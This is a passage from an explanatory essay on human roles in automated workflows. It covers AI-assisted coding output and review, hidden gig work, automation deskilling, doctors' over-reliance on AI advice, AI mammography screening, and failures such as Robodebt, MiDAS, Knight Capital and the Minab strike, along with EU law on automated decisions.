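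The company reached its target. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A more conservative estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is that using AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two other methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although these methods may underestimate gains that grow with practice. The evidence that AI increased output is fairly convincing, but the size of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

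Human review didn't keep up with the code being written. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss many problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

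This looks like the chaining model in practice. As AI wrote more of the code, the company let more changes pass from one AI step to another without a second person looking at them, though each change's author may still have checked it. The company also had to pay for the AI, which is free in the model. Its spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

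Developers can produce more pull requests without finishing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the year before. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unsupervised.

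| Measure | Level after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as high |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 times |

The increase in commits is the 180% in the paper's headline result, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally at a stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

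$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where *A* is what AI supplies and *H* is human effort. Starting from 1 for each, doubling *A* raises output *Y* by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of *A* raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any fixed weights at this elasticity there is a limit to what AI can add while human effort stays the same.

That limit can move if AI also takes over the work people still do. The company in He and colleagues' study had begun using AI this way for reviewing. The GitHub estimates describe the tools of 2022 to early 2026, so they are a poor guide to what happens once AI also prepares the releases. They also come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

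Additional releases may not be worth much to users either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the use of new apps during the apps' first three months. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

The two studies support the idea behind both models, that speeding up one step helps much less when other steps limit the overall pace. They give less support to the focus mechanism. If programmers had spent the time they saved on the remaining human tasks, reviews should have become more thorough. Instead, the median reviewer at the company still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. But the company had set a target for the number of pull requests, not for review quality, so its developers had good reason to spend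 their time writing more code.

Neither study measured wages, and the company's figures are only weak evidence about jobs. Its pull requests tripled while the number per active developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. The additional people may have included new employees and managers who had rarely written code before, but the company does not seem to have used the gain to employ fewer programmers.

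## The people who remain inside automated workflows

When a workflow can't finish a case, a person usually has to. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) tells a story of how this can happen at the ride company Uber. The characters are invented, but the story draws on time the researchers spent with people who do such jobs.

Uber checks drivers' identities with selfies, and a driver called Sam has shaved off his beard, so his new selfie doesn't match the photo on file. The software suspends his account without telling him while a passenger in Chicago waits. It sends both photos to CrowdFlower, a company that distributes small online jobs, and a woman called Ayesha accepts this one at her kitchen table in Hyderabad. She compares the two thumbnails as a timer counts down, sees the same eyes and dimples in both, and clicks "okay". This restores Sam's account as he pulls up to the kerb.

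Uber's designers planned for photos that don't match, but not for the possible reasons, so they left a person to judge those. Ayesha can overrule the software, which some officials working with automated systems have been unable to do. But she can't telephone Sam or ask for another photo, and if she runs out of time, she isn't paid. Someone else reviews her answer, and if the reviewer rejects it, she has no real way to object.

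According to Gray and Suri, about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, depended on a check like this one. The software was therefore not enough by itself, although passengers saw only the driver. The example is weaker evidence that the work needs judgement, because comparing two faces is a narrow task and better software could probably do most of it.

### Exceptions that no component recognises

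Suppose instead that Sam lends his account to a cousin who looks like him. The software finds a match, and Ayesha never sees the photos. This kind of exception is more dangerous because the workflow treats it as an ordinary case. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Better training for Ayesha would not prevent an error of omission here, because the workflow does not send her the case to review.

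An insurer's records can hide such cases too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are exceptions. A warning flag sends 90 of them to handlers, along with 400 ordinary claims, and the handlers decide all 490 correctly. The review department's record is perfect, but ten exceptions are among the 9,510 claims that the workflow settled alone. If the insurer audits *n* of those claims at random, its chance of finding at least one of the ten is about

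$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{9{,}510}\right)^{10}.$$

With 300 audits the chance is 27%. For a 95% chance, the insurer would have to audit about 2,500 claims, and the auditors would still have to recognise an exception when they saw one.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a program that scored 13,896 mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The sample was chosen to include many cancers. Of the 1,254 women with cancer, 80% got the highest score, but 26 got the lowest. If a clinic had sent home everyone with a score of 1, it would have sent home those 26 women, and staff could not have told from the scores that they had cancer.

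However, radiologists had also missed 23 of the 26 cancers, which came to light only between screenings. Relying on the program for the lowest scores would have meant missing just three of the 949 cancers the radiologists found. Unrecognised exceptions are dangerous, but a workflow doesn't necessarily produce more of them than people do.

### The staff behind Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops have no checkout. Cameras and sensors detect what each customer takes, and software charges for it after the customer leaves. In 2023 the news site The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train it and double-checked some purchases. According to USA Today, The Information also reported that staff had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, although Amazon wanted only 50.

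The story spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon removed the system from its American grocery shops. Some versions claimed that people in India watched customers shop. Amazon (2024) said such reports were wrong, and that its staff label data while software produces the receipts without anyone watching live video. A spokesperson told Retail Dive that staff may also check "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software cannot determine a purchase with confidence.

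In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said that 700 in 1,000 sounded high and denied that the figure described receipts. He said staff had labelled a significant share of visits to the first large shops, but did so after the visits, to train the software. He would not say what share of receipts people review. The Information also complained, in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, that others had distorted its story. It noted that Amazon disputed the number of staff but agreed that they checked some purchases.

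The reason staff looked at a visit matters because labelling prepares the software in advance, as writing the form reader's instruction does, while checking receipts continues for as long as people shop. Amazon says the software was enough for the vast majority of visits, but according to the other account it was far from enough in 2022. Amazon has not published the figure that would settle this, though in both accounts some purchases needed a person.

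Kumar also said that the system can't audit itself, so people check a small sample of videos, particularly from visits where the software's confidence was close to the threshold for a review. These visits are useful for improving the software, but they don't include mistakes the software made with high confidence. Shoppers will probably complain if they are charged for a sandwich they put back, but they may not report getting one for free.

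The withdrawal from grocery shops is poor evidence that the technology failed. Kumar said that people doing a large shop wanted to see a running total, and that smart trolleys cost less because the number a shop needs depends on how many customers it has, not on its floor area. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but more than 360 locations run by other companies use Just Walk Out.

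### Hidden work online

Uber was one of many companies using hidden workers. Gray and Suri studied four online work platforms over five years, with more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India. Joan, in Houston, judged pictures that users of social media and dating sites had reported as offensive. She could earn about $40 in a ten-hour day. Kala, an electrical engineering graduate in Bangalore, decided whether phrases contained adult content, and asked her teenage sons when she didn't know the slang. MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you* also describes people who transcribed recordings for Amazon's Alexa and callers who sometimes stood in for Google's telephone assistant.

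Software gave these workers their tasks, checked their answers and paid them. Their work was organised much like that of Prony's clerks, but the clerks only had to add, while Kala had to know what teenagers mean. Where such workers decided live cases, unintelligent parts were not enough to run the service, however automatic it looked. Other workers only prepared the software. Justin, a father at home with two young sons, looked up "camelback couch" and then labelled pictures of furniture so that a search engine could learn what the term meant.

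Gray and Suri argue that we can't be sure this work will ever end. When software learns one task, engineers attempt a harder one and need people for the parts software can't yet do. Gray and Suri call this the *paradox of automation's last mile*. Their research is strong evidence that companies hid a lot of human work, but it can't show that people will always be needed for it. They did the research before today's general models existed, and those models could presumably recognise the sofa and explain the slang.

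### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to the skills of the people who remain, writing about pilots and industrial plant operators. She argued that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks, and have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

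Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After months of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet he takes over only when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get that feel.

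Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may tell operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps a tank full may open the inlet further as a leak grows, so the level looks normal until the inlet can't open any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

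She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

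Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to office work, because a claims handler can leave a puzzling claim until tomorrow, and she thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time. But lack of practice is a problem in offices too. If the workflow settles all the easy claims, new handlers will see only hard ones and may never learn what a normal claim looks like. Experienced handlers can hide this problem for years. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from manual control.

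Some direct evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. After AI became routine, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study compared two periods, so another change between them may explain the fall, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on deskilling as still scarce. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor could therefore lose some skill and still do better overall, as long as the AI is available and works.

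### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Even a skilled person may accept a machine's mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. After recording their answer to a question, they saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a language model that searches medical literature. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

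Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

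The doctors had good reason to take the sources seriously. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question found a supporting source, and 66% when they did not. Where a source seemed to support CORA, its advice corrected 93 of the doctors' wrong answers and led them to change 15 right answers to wrong ones. But a misleading source looks the same as a good one, so the doctors were least able to catch CORA's mistakes when those mistakes were most convincing. The 35% and 92% figures come from few decisions, though, and questions with misleading sources may also have been harder.

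*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on a machine if they decide before seeing its advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study always decided first, so doctors who see the advice immediately might do worse. Explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easy to check. Training in AI doesn't seem to fully prevent over-reliance either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, gave some doctors advice containing errors. Sánchez reports that the advice misled them despite their training.

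Harm can be much rarer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help made pathologists less accurate in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Both are percentages of all observations, including those where the AI was right. Counted the same way, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned a right answer in 3.1% of decisions.

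Adding a person may also help less than expected. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more favourable trial from the same year, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI were still not clearly better than AI alone. These results count against the idea that a person at the end of a workflow will reliably catch mistakes. They don't show that unintelligent parts are enough, because GPT-4 is a general model.

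### The Swedish mammography trial

A workflow can divide the work between people and AI more successfully. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

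The table combines the trial's main results with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and detection rates from Sánchez. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
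|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If every reading counts equally and *h* is the share of women whose mammograms had two readers, then

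$$\frac{1+h}{2} = 1-0.442,$$

which makes *h* about 12%. The software therefore saved a second reading for nearly nine women in ten, but never the first.

This arrangement helps with exceptions that the software doesn't recognise, because a cancer with a low score still reaches a radiologist, who may see it. People and software also tend to miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared a program with the first of two radiologists on 249,402 Danish screenings. When the program was set to clear about as many healthy women as the radiologists did, it detected 1,273 cancers and they detected 1,291. But the program detected more of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings (117, compared with the radiologists' 39), and fewer of the cancers that screening had found.

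The Swedish trial could also detect missed cancers, because many of them eventually cause symptoms. If a low score had made the single reader careless, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, should have become more common. An insurer has no similar way to detect unfair refusals that customers accept without complaint.

The evidence for a drop in interval cancers is weaker than ecancer's headline figure of a 12% reduction suggests. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, and some may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers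 that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still has to read each mammogram. But no group in the trial had its mammograms read by software alone, so the results can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds. Sánchez describes a program that already screens people with diabetes for eye disease and needs no specialist to check its results. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

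The trial also does not resolve Bainbridge's concern, because its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and most had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. Radiologists who train with the software from the start may be less able to find a cancer that it scores as low risk.

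## What happened when automated processes were given authority

In the Swedish mammography trial, software scored the images but a radiologist still read every one. Governments and companies have also let automated processes make decisions alone, sometimes about whether a person owes money or has committed fraud. The best-documented case, Australia's Robodebt, did not need AI because its central step was dividing a person's income by a number of fortnights.

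### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the government pays them less for fortnights when they earn more. The Department of Human Services already compared these earnings with tax records, and its staff reviewed some of the discrepancies each year. Believing that many more people had reported too little, it began a scheme in 2015 to automate these reviews and carry out far more of them. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined what the department had done. Extracts from its report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describe a workflow of five steps:

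1. *Data match.* A program compared the income employers had reported to the tax office for a whole year with the income the person had reported to the department. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.
2. *Letter.* The department told the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. *Averaging.* If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review.
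4. *Debt.* If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the program recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.
5. *Recovery.* The department took money from people's current benefits. It pursued former recipients through debt collectors and could seize their tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above $150.

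| Per fortnight | First half, employed | Second half, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit allowed by the averaged income | no claim | $90 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $510 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is $6,630, and the penalty raises it to $7,293. She owes nothing, but averaging has moved income from months when she received no benefit into months when she did. The program could have avoided this error by averaging only over the months she worked, but the employment dates it received were not always accurate.

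Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

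Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the person's file, talked to the person and could ask employers for information. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often when the person agreed that the result matched their real income. Deciding whether a discrepancy was an overpayment therefore required some judgement. Under the new scheme, recipients had to do most of the investigating themselves, and might have to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights five years earlier.

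Before the full launch, the department's pilot results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Managers continued anyway, and measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

### The legal finding and the failure of appeals

The Royal Commission found that averaging did not follow the method for calculating income in the Social Security Act. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Solicitor-General had already advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Soon afterwards, in a case brought by a former recipient, Deanna Amato, the government consented to a Federal Court order that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

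The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who had not paid anything. In June 2026 a court approved a second class-action settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over $2.4 billion. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

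Some people successfully challenged their debts. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, each of which settled only one person's case. Many other people never challenged their debts, because disadvantage, disability or distress kept them from answering the letter. The program treated them as if they had agreed with the employer's figure.

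Staff who noticed errors had little power to correct them. A worker told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts, and that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. In this respect they had less authority than Ayesha, who could overrule Uber's software about a selfie.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, but officials had hidden important evidence. The Department of Social Services had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell,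 had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including the former minister Scott Morrison.

Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that a formula can mislead honest officials, because some officials knew about the problem and concealed it. The debts would have been just as unlawful if clerks had averaged the incomes by hand. But that would have required a great many clerks, and the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases. Automation made a bad policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, and removed the officers who would have looked at the individual files.

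### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, which issued automated fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS could spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in eight weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the five they spent on unemployment benefit.

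MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it also decided whether people had lied. The agency sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire about the discrepancy, and if they did not answer in time, the system could record fraud without anyone reading the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive requires judgement, and a missing reply is poor evidence of intent.

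The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system made automatically and concluded that 93% were wrong. Appeals had prevented little of the harm because the agency often sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal.

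In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state later settled for $20 million. Most of the blame belongs to the people who chose the penalties and decided that silence could prove fraud. But automating the findings also mattered, because an official who had to sign each accusation might have asked what the evidence was.

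### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials and judges did much more of the damage themselves. The tax administration paid parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance, and parents had to pay the rest. Suppose a parent received €8,000 towards a €10,000 bill but could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under the administration's strict reading of the law, the parent could have to repay the whole €8,000.

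In this case, a policy set by officials, rather than automation, removed the judgement of whether a gap of €500 justified reclaiming sixteen times as much. The automated part was a risk model, which selected applications for officials to check and used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

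Parents could appeal to a human judge, but appeals failed because judges applied the same all-or-nothing rule, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents. The risk model's error rate would not measure that harm well, because even a parent whom the model correctly selected for a missing payment could receive a ruinous bill.

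### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Robodebt lasted more than four years, so people had time to stop it once they knew what was wrong. A faster process can leave too little time to stop it, even when everyone wants to. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes how this happened to a company that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

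Knight used a program called a router to divide large orders into smaller ones. An old part of the program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, used a counter to track when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter without testing whether the old part still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old part. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started the old part, which no longer stopped when customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

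In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not act on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on the old part there as well.

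Knight's staff were intelligent, but they could not work out the cause as quickly as the router could trade. A simple automatic limit would have helped more than a better explanation. The SEC notes that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The main screen for monitoring risk did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to remember them.

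The Knight case also counts against the idea that narrow components are safe because each can do only a little. The router only sent orders, but it could send them very quickly and with the company's money. Unlike in Robodebt, no official was hiding the truth. Knight's managers were responsible for the missing controls, but their good intentions made little difference once trading began.

### The strike on a school in Minab

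On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other reports give slightly different numbers.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

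Most of what is known about the role of AI comes from unnamed officials. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that staff had relied too much on the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders choose targets. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, although the officials could not explain why. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing lists of possible targets from hours to minutes. The officials also blamed the rush to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day and cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command, which carried out the strike, had reduced its team from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the school.

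A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. But according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a function that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that software could have done such a check, but does not show that Palantir had promised one.

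The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school strike by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A spokesperson had earlier said only that the incident remained under investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decision about what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the available reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself.

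Former officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blame people rather than AI, because people were supposed to keep the data up to date. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an AI failure. If Maven correctly displayed a wrong database entry, it worked as designed, but it could still have contributed to the deaths by leading people to trust the entry or leaving them less time to check it. The same article says Maven used Anthropic's general model Claude to rank targets, but the published accounts do not show whether Claude had any part in this strike, so Minab is an uncertain example of what unintelligent components do.

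United Nations investigators judged the people in charge more harshly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. They also said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The officials' account in the Los Angeles Times does not mention this intelligence and focuses on the old classification. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is hard to tell how the two explanations are related.

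### Responsibility divided among many parts

At Minab, an analyst recorded the changes, Palantir supplied software, planners used it, and commanders approved the strike. Each could say that another part of the process should have caught the mistake. Political theorists call this *the problem of many hands*. Dividing work into steps tends to make it worse, because a person who handles only one step can easily assume that checking is someone else's job.

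A long chain of reviews can also look safer than it is, because extra reviewers, like von Neumann's copied circuits, add little protection when they all fail together. Suppose four reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a target is really a school. They will all miss it only once in 16 times if they investigate independently, but they may miss it almost every time if they all consult the same outdated database.

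The designer of a workflow can reduce this problem by making one person responsible for the result and giving that person the power to stop the process. Robodebt shows that a job title is not enough. The tax office supplied the income data without taking specific steps to check that every use of it was lawful, one department ran the scheme, and another was responsible for the policy behind it. Responsibility was hard to trace, but investigators with the power to obtain documents and question witnesses identified two officials who had misled others, more than ten years after the scheme was first proposed.

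Investigators could find deception in emails and meeting notes, but they may have more difficulty with harm that nobody intended. At Knight, for instance, a technician missed a server, managers required no second check, and engineers left old code in place, all of which contributed to the loss. The SEC held the company responsible for inadequate controls. That seems sensible for large workflows, since it does not require finding one person who caused everything.

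### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

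When one company calculates a score and another uses it, it can be unclear which of them makes the decision. The German company SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA disclosed the score but withheld details of how it was calculated. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

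In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the woman could have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, while the bank could say a person had decided but would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The ruling closes one of the gaps that appear when organisations divide a decision.

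If another company gave the car insurer a fraud score of 0.7, and the payment rule refused the claim because the score was above 0.6, a court following the reasoning in SCHUFA might treat the scoring itself as the decision. The Dutch risk model is a harder case because it selected files for review and officials then decided how much to reclaim.

Employers may try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each result. European data protection regulators say this person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything does not count. But even competent people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, as the dermatology study found, and it is hard to prove afterwards how carefully someone considered a case.

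The EU's AI Act, a separate law, will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act if it happened in Europe. The act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing income by 26. Article 22 is better suited to Robodebt because it does not depend on whether a process is intelligent. The AI Act would not cover the Minab strike either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

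The right to contest a decision helps only people who know that something is wrong and have the time and evidence to prove it, as Australia had already discovered. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear way to seek review, but it also wanted departments to publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The last two proposals are more promising for systematic errors, because an expert who saw the averaging rule could have found the mistake without waiting for hundreds of thousands of people to look for old payslips.

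### Would people have done better?

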